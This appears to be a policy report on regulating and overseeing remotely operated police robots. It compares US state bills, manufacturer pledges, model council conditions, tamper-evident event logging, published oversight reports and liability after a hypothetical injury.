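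The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* got further than the other bills still pending in 2026. The House passed it by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May, and it went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day. The formal session ended on 31 July. A month later, LegiScan's *MA H5444* still listed the bill in that committee, with no action since May. The legislature can pass bills in informal sessions until January 2027, but a single objection can block a bill in those sessions. The law firm Mintz (2026) had suggested that legislators might add the text to an economic development bill, so that bill is also worth checking. An earlier version of H.5444 expired in a House committee at the end of 2024.

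News accounts make the bill's police exemption sound broader than it is. Young wrote in *Mass. House approves `weaponized' drone bill* that police could still use armed robots for "imminent threats", but the text allows this only to destroy property during such a threat. Although Young's summary would cover a repeat of the Dallas bombing, the text would not allow one, because the target was a man. The California committee reached the same conclusion about the similar exemption in AB 2681.

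H.5444 also appears to contain a drafting error. Its third clause permits training for the uses in the second clause and in the third clause itself, but not for those in the first, which covers explosives. Read literally, the bill would let a bomb squad use an armed robot on a real bomb but not practise doing so.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2681, which had passed both chambers unanimously, because it would have limited potentially beneficial police uses of robots, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. After the veto, Akilah Weber Pierson, the legislator who had introduced AB 2681, introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), which would have exempted every government employee acting in the course of the job, but it also failed.

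Applying the bills to the example loader, with police driving it remotely, makes their differences clearer. No court has interpreted the bills, so some answers are only probable.

| Bill | Release gas at a barricaded man | Break a wall to save a hostage from imminent death | Block or lift an occupied car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H.5444 and A399** | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably forbidden, because it restrains the people inside |
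| **S3049** | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, because falling masonry could injure someone | Forbidden if it could injure anyone |
| **AB 2681** | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the crew removes the gas dispenser first |
| **SB 93** | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

H.5444 and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), bill A399, forbid anyone to use a robot to physically restrain a person. Their exceptions for police do not clearly cover restraint. A court might decide that only gripping someone's body counts as restraint. If it decided that blocking their car counts too, the police would lose the loader's safest use, which is parking in front of a gunman's car.

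AB 2681 had the opposite fault. A claw designed to lift cars is not designed to injure anyone, so it would probably not have counted as a weapon. Once the crew had removed the gas dispenser, they could have lifted a car with a child inside without breaking the ban.

Both faults come from regulating the robot's equipment when the danger depends on how police use the robot. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) comes closer to regulating use, because it would ban any police use of a robot that "can potentially cause injury". But almost any movement of a 4.5-tonne machine can injure someone, and the bill would also ban using robots to observe civilians, so a police department could barely use a robot at all. A proposal by the New York City council member Jennifer Gutierrez would ban arming police robots and any use *likely* to cause injury, according to CBS News' *NYC Council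 member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. That wording would allow a crew to use the machine if they kept people well away from it.

A better clause for the loader would forbid police from using the body or tools of a remotely operated machine against a person or an occupied vehicle, then list the exceptions. The clause could let police block a car without touching it while someone's life is in danger, and require a higher standard for any action beyond that.

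All five bills also share a gap. They define a robot as a machine that works at a distance from its operator or by itself, so a TAC-CAT no longer counts as one when an officer is in the cab. A department could avoid the restrictions by putting an officer there, which would also put the officer in danger.

### Officer safety against the risk of more force

The best case police make for having the robot involves situations where officers would otherwise use a gun. After the Dallas bombing, the police chief said other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. San Francisco's chief said in 2022 that police hoped never to kill anyone with a robot but needed the option to save lives. The gunman in the parked car is a stronger example, because officers might not have to shoot him if the robot blocked his car.

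San Diego's police also say that the TAC-CAT can release gas more safely than officers who throw canisters by hand, persuade suspects to surrender sooner, and reach people trapped by floods or fires. They describe it as a defensive tool. These benefits are plausible, but neither published document includes measurements of them. Chicago's Tasers did not measurably reduce gunfire, so a council should ask for evidence that the loader would reduce it.

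Critics expect robots to increase the total amount of force police use. The ACLU argues that police will inevitably overuse force that they can apply remotely and without risk to themselves, and that poor signals will make it less accurate. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, calls for a moratorium on lethal and less-lethal force by robots, partly because police already lack effective oversight and are legally protected from liability for wrongdoing. It also reminds campaigners who fear that regulation would legitimise armed robots that, without regulation, very little stops a department from using them now.

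EFF, a digital rights group, has opposed armed police robots since 2021. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, argues that San Francisco's ban is too narrow because it covers only deadly force. EFF wants laws to meet these conditions:

- They cover both drones and ground robots.
- They forbid all bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and physical blows.
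- They stop cities and states from buying armed machines.

In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published by EFF on 30 November 2026, Guariglia (2026) wrote that no laws protect Americans from police who enforce the law with armed drones and robots. This is slightly overstated, because Virginia, for instance, bars its police from deploying armed drones, and California's police need a council's approval. But neither state forbids police to use force with a ground robot.

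The two sides disagree less about the example loader than their language suggests. A ban on bodily harm would stop the crew from releasing gas at a person or lifting an occupied car, but it would still let them block the car without touching it, which is the police's best example. The two sides mainly disagree about the rare case in which blocking fails and someone is about to die. Police want permission in advance for that case, while critics expect permission for rare cases to spread to ordinary ones. Nobody has data on enough cases to settle this, so a council can reasonably start by allowing only blocking and require the police to justify anything further.

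### Promises from manufacturers

Boston Dynamics sells robots to police, but it supports a ban on armed robots. It sponsored AB 2681, and in July 2025 it testified for the Massachusetts legislation together with MassRobotics and the trade association AUVSI. The company has a commercial reason to support a ban, because it believes that armed robots make the public less willing to accept its products. The ban it supports would still let police buy unarmed robots.

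The same concern motivated the 2022 pledge that Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four others signed after a video of a rifle bolted to a robot dog was widely shared. According to the committee's analysis of AB 2681, the pledge has exceptions for military uses. None of the six signatories makes armoured loaders.

An internal ethics board can advise and embarrass a company without having the power to stop it, as happened at Axon, which makes the Taser. In spring 2022 Axon's board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such a drone for schools anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project amid a national backlash, but it can resume the project whenever it likes.

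Skydio sells drones to many American police departments. In June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had wrongly led people to believe it would prevent the military from arming its drones. He called it "misguided" for a company to write such bans. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict how any customer uses its drones. Bry was asked about the military, so his remarks support that conclusion only indirectly for police. They do show that the limits on a customer's use of the drones can change without a vote by its city's elected officials.

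Some armed products come from companies rather than police agencies. EFF reports that Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, with drones designed to crash into a gunman or spray him with irritants. H.5444 would restrain such a company unless the company obtained a waiver, but a law like S3049 would not, because it binds only the police.

A city should therefore put its limits in local law and repeat them in the purchase contract. The contract could forbid the maker to supply a weapon mount or enable a new way of using force without the council's consent, and it should remain binding if another company buys the maker. The maker's own policy would then be an extra protection, and the city's limits would still apply if the maker dropped it.

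### Decisions made outside the city

A city council has no vote on robots that federal agencies bring into its streets. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robot dogs and related equipment, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας*, which cites a government funding document. At the article's estimate of $75,000 each, the money would buy at most 13 to 26 robots. A senior official at the Department of Homeland Security said the robots could check buildings before officers go in. The article does not establish that ICE has bought them.

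Boston Dynamics' contract terms would forbid ICE to arm the robots, but AB 481 would not apply, because it covers only state and local agencies. A state ban such as H.5444 might not help either. It exempts the Department of Defense and the National Guard and does not mention ICE, but federal law generally prevents states from prosecuting federal agents for carrying out authorised duties. A city can still forbid its own officers to help in an operation where another agency's robot uses force in a way the city does not allow.

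The American Security Robotics Act, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies tied to China and other designated adversaries, with exceptions for some security and police work. It would also stop agencies from funding such robots through grants, according to Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*. A police department that relies on a federal grant could therefore be unable to buy a robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The bill addresses the real risks of hidden access and remote control, but it would not limit what an American-made robot may do to a person.

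International talks have even less bearing on the loader. In November 2026, governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Guariglia reports that experts there warned that few rules exist for a technology that has advanced rapidly. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. The conference's final document is the best source for the outcome, because speeches and drafts are not binding.

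Any agreement the governments reached would not cover a police officer who drives a loader into a man's car, because the treaty governs weapons in armed conflict and the talks concerned weapons that select targets by themselves. The talks could still influence police policy indirectly, for instance if state legislators put a definition of human control agreed for armies into their bills.

### What a council could approve

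The council in the example loader's city does not have to accept or reject the whole machine. It can approve the uses for which the police have evidence and refuse the rest. Its resolution might read like this:

- **Uses.** The police may block an occupied car without touching it. They may not lift one, and the claw stays in the workshop until an independent assessor accepts a safety case for lifting.
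- **Published facts.** The police publish the loader's weight, top speed and stopping distances, and what it does in each task when the link fails.
- **Tests.** The council receives every test series, including the failed ones.
- **Loans.** Another agency may use the loader only with the city's own crew and under the city's rules.
- **Changes.** A new tool, a new use of force or self-driving software needs another vote.
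- **Expiry.** The approval ends after two years unless the council renews it.

The condition on loans matters because a borrowed robot may be used in towns whose councils never discussed it. San Diego's TAC-CAT, for example, will be available to agencies across the county under mutual aid agreements.

Police may object that publishing how the loader fails would help a gunman. The objection is reasonable for details such as radio frequencies, which police can show to the oversight board in private. The loader's stopping distance would help a gunman much less, and a neighbour standing nearby could need to know it. If a safe state is dangerous once a suspect knows about it, the engineers should change it, because he may discover it anyway.

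The council should also decide whether a commander may do something that the resolution does not mention. The safer rule is that the police may not use the loader against a person in any way the council has not approved. Otherwise, an improvised bomb like the one in Dallas would be allowed until the council forbade it. A commander who breaks the rule to save a life can explain the decision afterwards to people outside the department who have the event log in front of them.

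## Checking the robot's conduct in service

A council that lets the police use the loader to block cars, but not to lift them, needs to know whether the crew obeyed. Its members were not at the siege, so what they can learn depends on what the machine recorded, who kept the recording and what the police published.

### What the event log must hold

The event log is a protected record of what the loader sensed, what people told it to do and what it did. To reconstruct a use of force, an investigator needs at least seven kinds of information:

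| Record | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| **Sensor data**, such as load, tilt, arm height and distance | How far had the car risen when the passenger cried out? |
| **The operator's view**, meaning the picture and sound she actually received | Could she have seen the child? |
| **Commands**, including each joystick movement and button press | Did she raise the arm, or did it rise by itself? |
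| **Machine suggestions**, such as labels and alarms | Did the software tell her that the car was empty? |
| **Overrides**, by people and by the runtime monitor | Who switched off a limit, and for how long? |
| **Software version and settings** | Had the testers approved this version? |
| **Clock times** | Did the warning come before the lift? |

The handheld controller has to record what its screen showed the operator. A poor radio link can blur or delay a sharp picture from the robot's camera, and an investigator who watched only the sharp version would blame the operator for missing something she never saw.

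Small clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose an officer's body camera records her shouting "child in the back" at 21:14:08, and the loader's log shows the lift command at 21:14:10. The operator seems to have ignored the warning. But if the loader's clock is three seconds ahead of the camera's, the operator gave the command one second before the shout. The crew should synchronise every clock before a callout, and the log should record any remaining difference.

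### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), by Winfield and colleagues, describes a rugged unit that continuously stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor outputs and the robot's internal status. Like other recorders, it keeps only the most recent data. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds.

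The loader should keep video of an entire siege. Recording four cameras and the operator's screen at 5 megabits per second each produces about 11 gigabytes an hour, or 90 gigabytes in eight hours. An ordinary memory card can hold that, so the maker has no good technical reason to discard the first hours of video.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the box also record the internal states of an ethical governor like Arkin's, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This works well for a filter that applies written rules, because the log can include the rule and the facts behind it, but a neural network's internal numbers mean little to a reader. The log for the loader's person detector should instead keep the original picture, the label and the exact software version, so that engineers can rerun the detector on the same picture.

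*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft open standard for this data recorder. A police buyer would have to add records that a companion robot doesn't need, such as who approved the use of force and what warning the crew gave.

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from zero to five for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers such as lawyers. A robot can score well for investigators because it records everything, but badly for the public because nobody nearby can tell what it is doing. The standard largely leaves the choice of level to whoever specifies the robot, so a buyer should ask which level the maker claims for each group. The standard may not apply to the loader until the self-driving upgrade.

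### Making tampering visible

An officer who regrets an order has a reason to delete ten seconds of the log. Engineers cannot always prevent this, but they can make it detectable with a hash function, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

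hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the newest record, H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

A skilled insider could alter the log and recalculate every fingerprint after the change. The loader should therefore send its latest fingerprint to a computer outside the police department every few seconds. A fingerprint is typically only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the video. Anyone who later alters the log would also have to alter the outside copy. Records made after the last successful message could still be altered, so the recorder needs a sealed chip that signs each fingerprint with a key that nobody can extract.

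A matching chain shows that nobody has changed the log since the loader wrote it, but not that the log is complete or true, because someone may have taped over a camera beforehand. The chain also cannot restore a deleted recording, so someone outside the police needs to keep a full copy.

The best holder of the robot's video is an inspector who answers to the city and not to the police chief. The police can keep a working copy for their criminal investigation, and an injured person's lawyer should be able to request a copy. Because the video may show the inside of people's homes, the inspector should keep it encrypted and record who watches it.

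The San Diego Police Department's draft policy gives its SWAT unit far more control over recordings. The TAC-CAT records only if a SWAT supervisor authorises it and the operator starts the recording. SWAT officers keep the recording until they impound it as evidence. They copy it to a portable drive, then wipe the original card. The policy describes no way for an outsider to check that the copy is complete. According to the department, SWAT officers also extract and copy the recordings from one of their FirstLook robots, small machines that they can throw into a room.

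The ICOR Mini-CALIBER, a 64-pound tracked robot, leaves even less evidence. SWAT officers can use it to release chemical agents inside a building, but the San Diego Police Department says it lacks the equipment to record the robot's video or sound. The robot's signal to its controller is unencrypted, so an outsider might be able to record the video even though the police cannot. However, a March 2024 version of the department's policy describes recordings on a memory card at the control station, and it is unclear from the two versions what changed.

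A robot that can gas or crush someone needs a log that starts when its engine does. Keeping cameras off by default is sensible for surveillance equipment because it protects residents' privacy, but for this robot the city can protect privacy by limiting who may open the log.

### What three people can check

The operator can check the robot but has little time to do so. An inspector with full access has time but arrives after the event. Members of the public usually have only the documents the police publish.

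| Question | Operator | Inspector | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the approved software running?** | The controller shows the version and checks its signature | Compares the loader's memory with the approved copy | Can read the version number if the police publish it |
| **Do the brakes still work?** | Does a short test before each callout | Repeats the measurements on several surfaces | Can compare published results with the promised stopping distance |
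| **Who is controlling the loader?** | Sees the current mode on her screen | Traces every handover in the log | Can read a sign or lamp if close enough |
| **Did the crew give the full warning?** | Watches the timer and listens | Compares the log with separate sound recordings | Depends on witnesses or a detailed report |
| **Was the force justified?** | Judges from a limited view under pressure | Compares her view with everything known later | Can rarely tell |

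To help people nearby, the loader should carry the department's name, a vehicle number and a telephone number in large letters. A white lamp could mean that an officer is driving it remotely, and a turquoise lamp that it is driving itself. A recorded voice should give the same information, because few people will know the colours and some cannot see them. The voice should also say whether an officer can hear people nearby, so that someone trying to surrender does not rely on speech when no officer can hear him.

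The lamp must take its signal from the circuit that controls the tracks. If it depends on a label in the main software, a fault could leave it white while the loader drives itself. A commander may need to switch the lamp off to avoid revealing the loader's position to a gunman, and the log should record that decision. Neighbours cannot learn from the lamp who authorised force, so the police should publish that afterwards.

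### Reading the published reports

California's AB 481 also requires the police to report on their military equipment every year. They must summarise how and why they used each type, what complaints they received, what their audits found, which rules they broke and how they responded. They must also hold a public meeting.

The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Military Equipment Report 2025* (2026) lists 36 uses of tracked robots, all to search buildings for armed or possibly armed suspects. Police used chemical agents in 19 incidents, but the report does not state whether a robot released any of them. The department reports no use-of-force complaints that specifically mention military equipment. The entry for violations is only "N/A", so it is unclear whether the department looked for violations and found none.

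The city's surveillance ordinance requires another report, which provides a check. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025) also counts 36 robot deployments. It lists 33 uses of the ICOR and about 23 of the FirstLook robots, which is consistent with that total if officers often took both types to the same incident. However, its table of police districts adds up to 32 and 22 uses respectively. The differences are small and may be clerical, but an outsider cannot tell which count is right or which incident is missing.

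The department's own planning division checked 36 cases and found no unauthorised use. The police call this audit independent because the division is separate from SWAT, but both answer to the same chief. The auditors also had no ICOR video. They could confirm that a robot went to a genuine SWAT incident, but they would have needed other evidence to learn what it did inside.

The rules make some violations impossible to identify. The San Diego Police Department allows commanders to authorise uses "not outlined within Department procedure" in unpredictable incidents, according to its military equipment report, which gives no count of such uses. Even if a resident learned that the police had used a robot in a way the policy never mentions, the department could answer that the commander had authorised it.

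A missing report is much easier to spot. AB 481 requires police to publish their reports and present them to city leaders. According to LAist, police in Santa Ana, California, prepared reports for 2023 and 2024 but did neither. The police chief called this an administrative oversight. Anyone who knew the deadline could have noticed the omission by checking the department's website.

For *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), staff at the New York City Department of Investigation reviewed all 36 of the police department's surveillance policies, examined purchase records and interviewed officials. The police had bought two Spot robots, which they call Digidogs, and covered them under an existing policy on cameras. The purchase records showed that each robot also had an arm that can lift 11 kilograms and open doors. The police had also bought a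 laser scanner and a gas sensor. The public policy did not disclose these abilities.

The auditors also checked the police's published claim that police cameras used no biometric measuring technology, apart from the patrol robot's heat sensors. They found that this was untrue of Digidog.

The Legal Aid Society could see that policies for new technologies were missing, and it complained that they were needed. But a resident could not have learned from the published policy that the police had bought a gas sensor. According to amNewYork, the inspector later reviewed police drones and found that officers had not followed the proper supervision protocol. That violation is also hard to detect without internal records.

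| Possible violation | Could an outsider detect it from published papers? |
|---|---|
| The police miss a reporting deadline | Yes |
| The police use a new robot without publishing a policy | Yes, if they announce the robot or someone photographs it |
| The police add an undisclosed tool | Rarely, unless a purchase record or photograph becomes public |
| No supervisor approved a deployment | No |
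| The crew released gas without a warning | No, unless a witness or a court case reveals it |

The police may not correct a violation even after it is found. The New York City Department of Investigation made 15 recommendations in its first review under the surveillance law, and the police rejected 14. But *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) reports that, of 275 recommendations on all subjects up to 2025, the police had fully implemented 58 per cent and rejected only 17 per cent. The inspector general must also publish how often the police refuse to hand over information, and other cities could copy this rule.

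The police department in the loader example could solve much of the reporting problem by publishing one line for each use, which would be easy at 30 uses a year. Each line would give the date, the task, who controlled each function, any warning given or force used, any injury, the software version and every departure from the rules. The inspector could then compare a random sample of lines with the logs.

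### Investigating an injury

Suppose the council has since accepted a safety case for lifting, and the crew lifts a gunman's car while the front of the loader is blocking it. A nine-year-old girl lying in the rear footwell breaks her wrist. No resident is in danger at the time.

After the ambulance crew has treated her, officers should support the car, photograph the claw and leave the loader's settings alone. The inspector takes the original memory card, the controller and the outside fingerprints, and blocks the maker's remote access. The inspector also secures the car, body-camera recordings, radio traffic and the negotiator's calls. Crew members should give separate accounts before they watch any video, because the footage may change what they remember.

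*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) organises these tasks around three questions: what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot, and other volunteers investigated it using interviews and black-box data. The inspector could test the loader's log the same way before anyone gets hurt, by trying to reconstruct a staged encounter she did not watch. If she cannot, the log needs more data. A real investigation would be harder than a mock one, since witnesses may fear losing their jobs.

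The inspector answers the first question with a timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:14:05 | The second warning ends |
| 21:14:11 | The software displays "rear seats empty" |
| 21:14:16 | An officer radios, "Back seat's clear" |
| 21:14:19 | The operator presses "officer reports car empty" |
| 21:14:25 | The commander says, "Don't wait, lift it" |
| 21:14:27 | The arm starts to rise |
| 21:14:36 | The man tells the negotiator that his daughter is in the back |

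The commander bears the most responsibility for the injury. He ordered the lift 20 seconds after the warning, although the rules required him to wait 60 and the block was already holding the car. The man might have mentioned his daughter if the police had waited. But he may have spoken only because the car had moved, so the inspector cannot be certain.

The operator was wrong to accept a report about only the seat, because she knew that an officer had to see every footwell. But the software's output had just reassured her, and the commander was pressing her to act. The maker is at fault for adding the label in an update three weeks earlier without telling the department. Its engineers should also have known that heat cameras detect little through glass.

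The department's rule was sound as written, but the controller had only one confirmation button for the whole car. According to earlier logs, operators had pressed it after reports that didn't mention the footwells, and supervisors had let this become normal. Replacing the commander wouldn't change that practice, so the department must add a separate confirmation for each seat and footwell.

The inspector should recommend these repairs without assigning percentages of blame, which would suggest more precision than she has. A separate team should decide on discipline or criminal charges. American police departments can order officers to answer questions or lose their jobs, but prosecutors generally cannot use those compelled answers against the officers, so mixing the inquiries could spoil a prosecution.

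How many machines the department suspends should depend on what else shares the cause:

| What went wrong | What stops immediately |
|---|---|
| An injury with no known cause | The function involved, on every loader |
| A faulty part or software version | Every function that depends on it, on every loader that has it |
| A crew breaks a clear rule | That crew's force tasks, and everyone's if other crews do the same |
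| The log is missing or someone has altered it | All use of that loader near people |

After the girl's injury, every loader should stop lifting. Blocking can resume once mechanics have restored the previous software and the inspector has confirmed that the new label does not affect blocking. The maker should warn other owners the same day. The oversight board, not the commander who wants the loader back, should decide when lifting may resume, and only after the crews have repeated the staged encounters.

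### Who pays for the injury?

The girl could sue several parties, but each has a possible defence. Section 1983, a federal law, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. She could argue that the commander unreasonably seized her by having the car raised. That argument might fail, because courts disagree about some cases in which police injure someone they did not know was there.

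The commander could then claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established constitutional rule. Showing that a rule was clearly established usually requires an earlier case with similar facts, and a plaintiff is unlikely to find one about lifting a car with a remotely driven loader. A court can also grant immunity without deciding whether the lift was unconstitutional, so the next victim would still have no precedent to cite.

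The city has no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) it is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. If the commander broke a good rule, the city may avoid paying. The girl would therefore need the earlier logs to show that supervisors tolerated the shortcut, and she might be unable to prove this if SWAT officers had wiped them.

She could also sue for negligence under state law, though deadlines and immunities vary by state. California usually requires a claim against a public body to be filed within six months. Texas allows some claims over negligent use of motor-driven equipment, but generally caps a city's liability at $250,000 per person and excludes deliberate wrongs such as assault. A city could argue that a deliberate lift falls under that exclusion, even though nobody meant to hurt her.

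Product liability law covers defects in a machine's design, manufacture or warnings. The misleading label gives her a reasonable case, but the maker would cite the officer's report and the commander's order. Her case would be weaker if the manual warned that the detector cannot see into footwells. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the European Union's new product liability directive counts software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

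She would face different obstacles if a federal agency operated the robot. Section 1983 does not cover federal officers, and the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue them directly for constitutional violations. She could sue the government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which has its own exceptions.

These defences can all succeed in the same case. A court might find that the operator acted reasonably given a dark picture, the city had a sound policy and the maker gave an adequate warning. The girl would then receive nothing, although everyone agrees she did nothing wrong. Isaacs and colleagues expect police robots to pose unusual problems for courts, but a city can act on these problems before judges resolve them.

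As a condition of approval, the council could require a promise to compensate anyone the loader injured who had threatened nobody, without requiring proof of fault. If the loader seriously injured such a person in 1 callout in 1,000, and each injury cost $2 million, 30 callouts a year would cost an average of $60,000. The city could insure against this. If insurers charged far more, the council would have a reason to ask the police what the insurers knew about the loader that the safety case left out.
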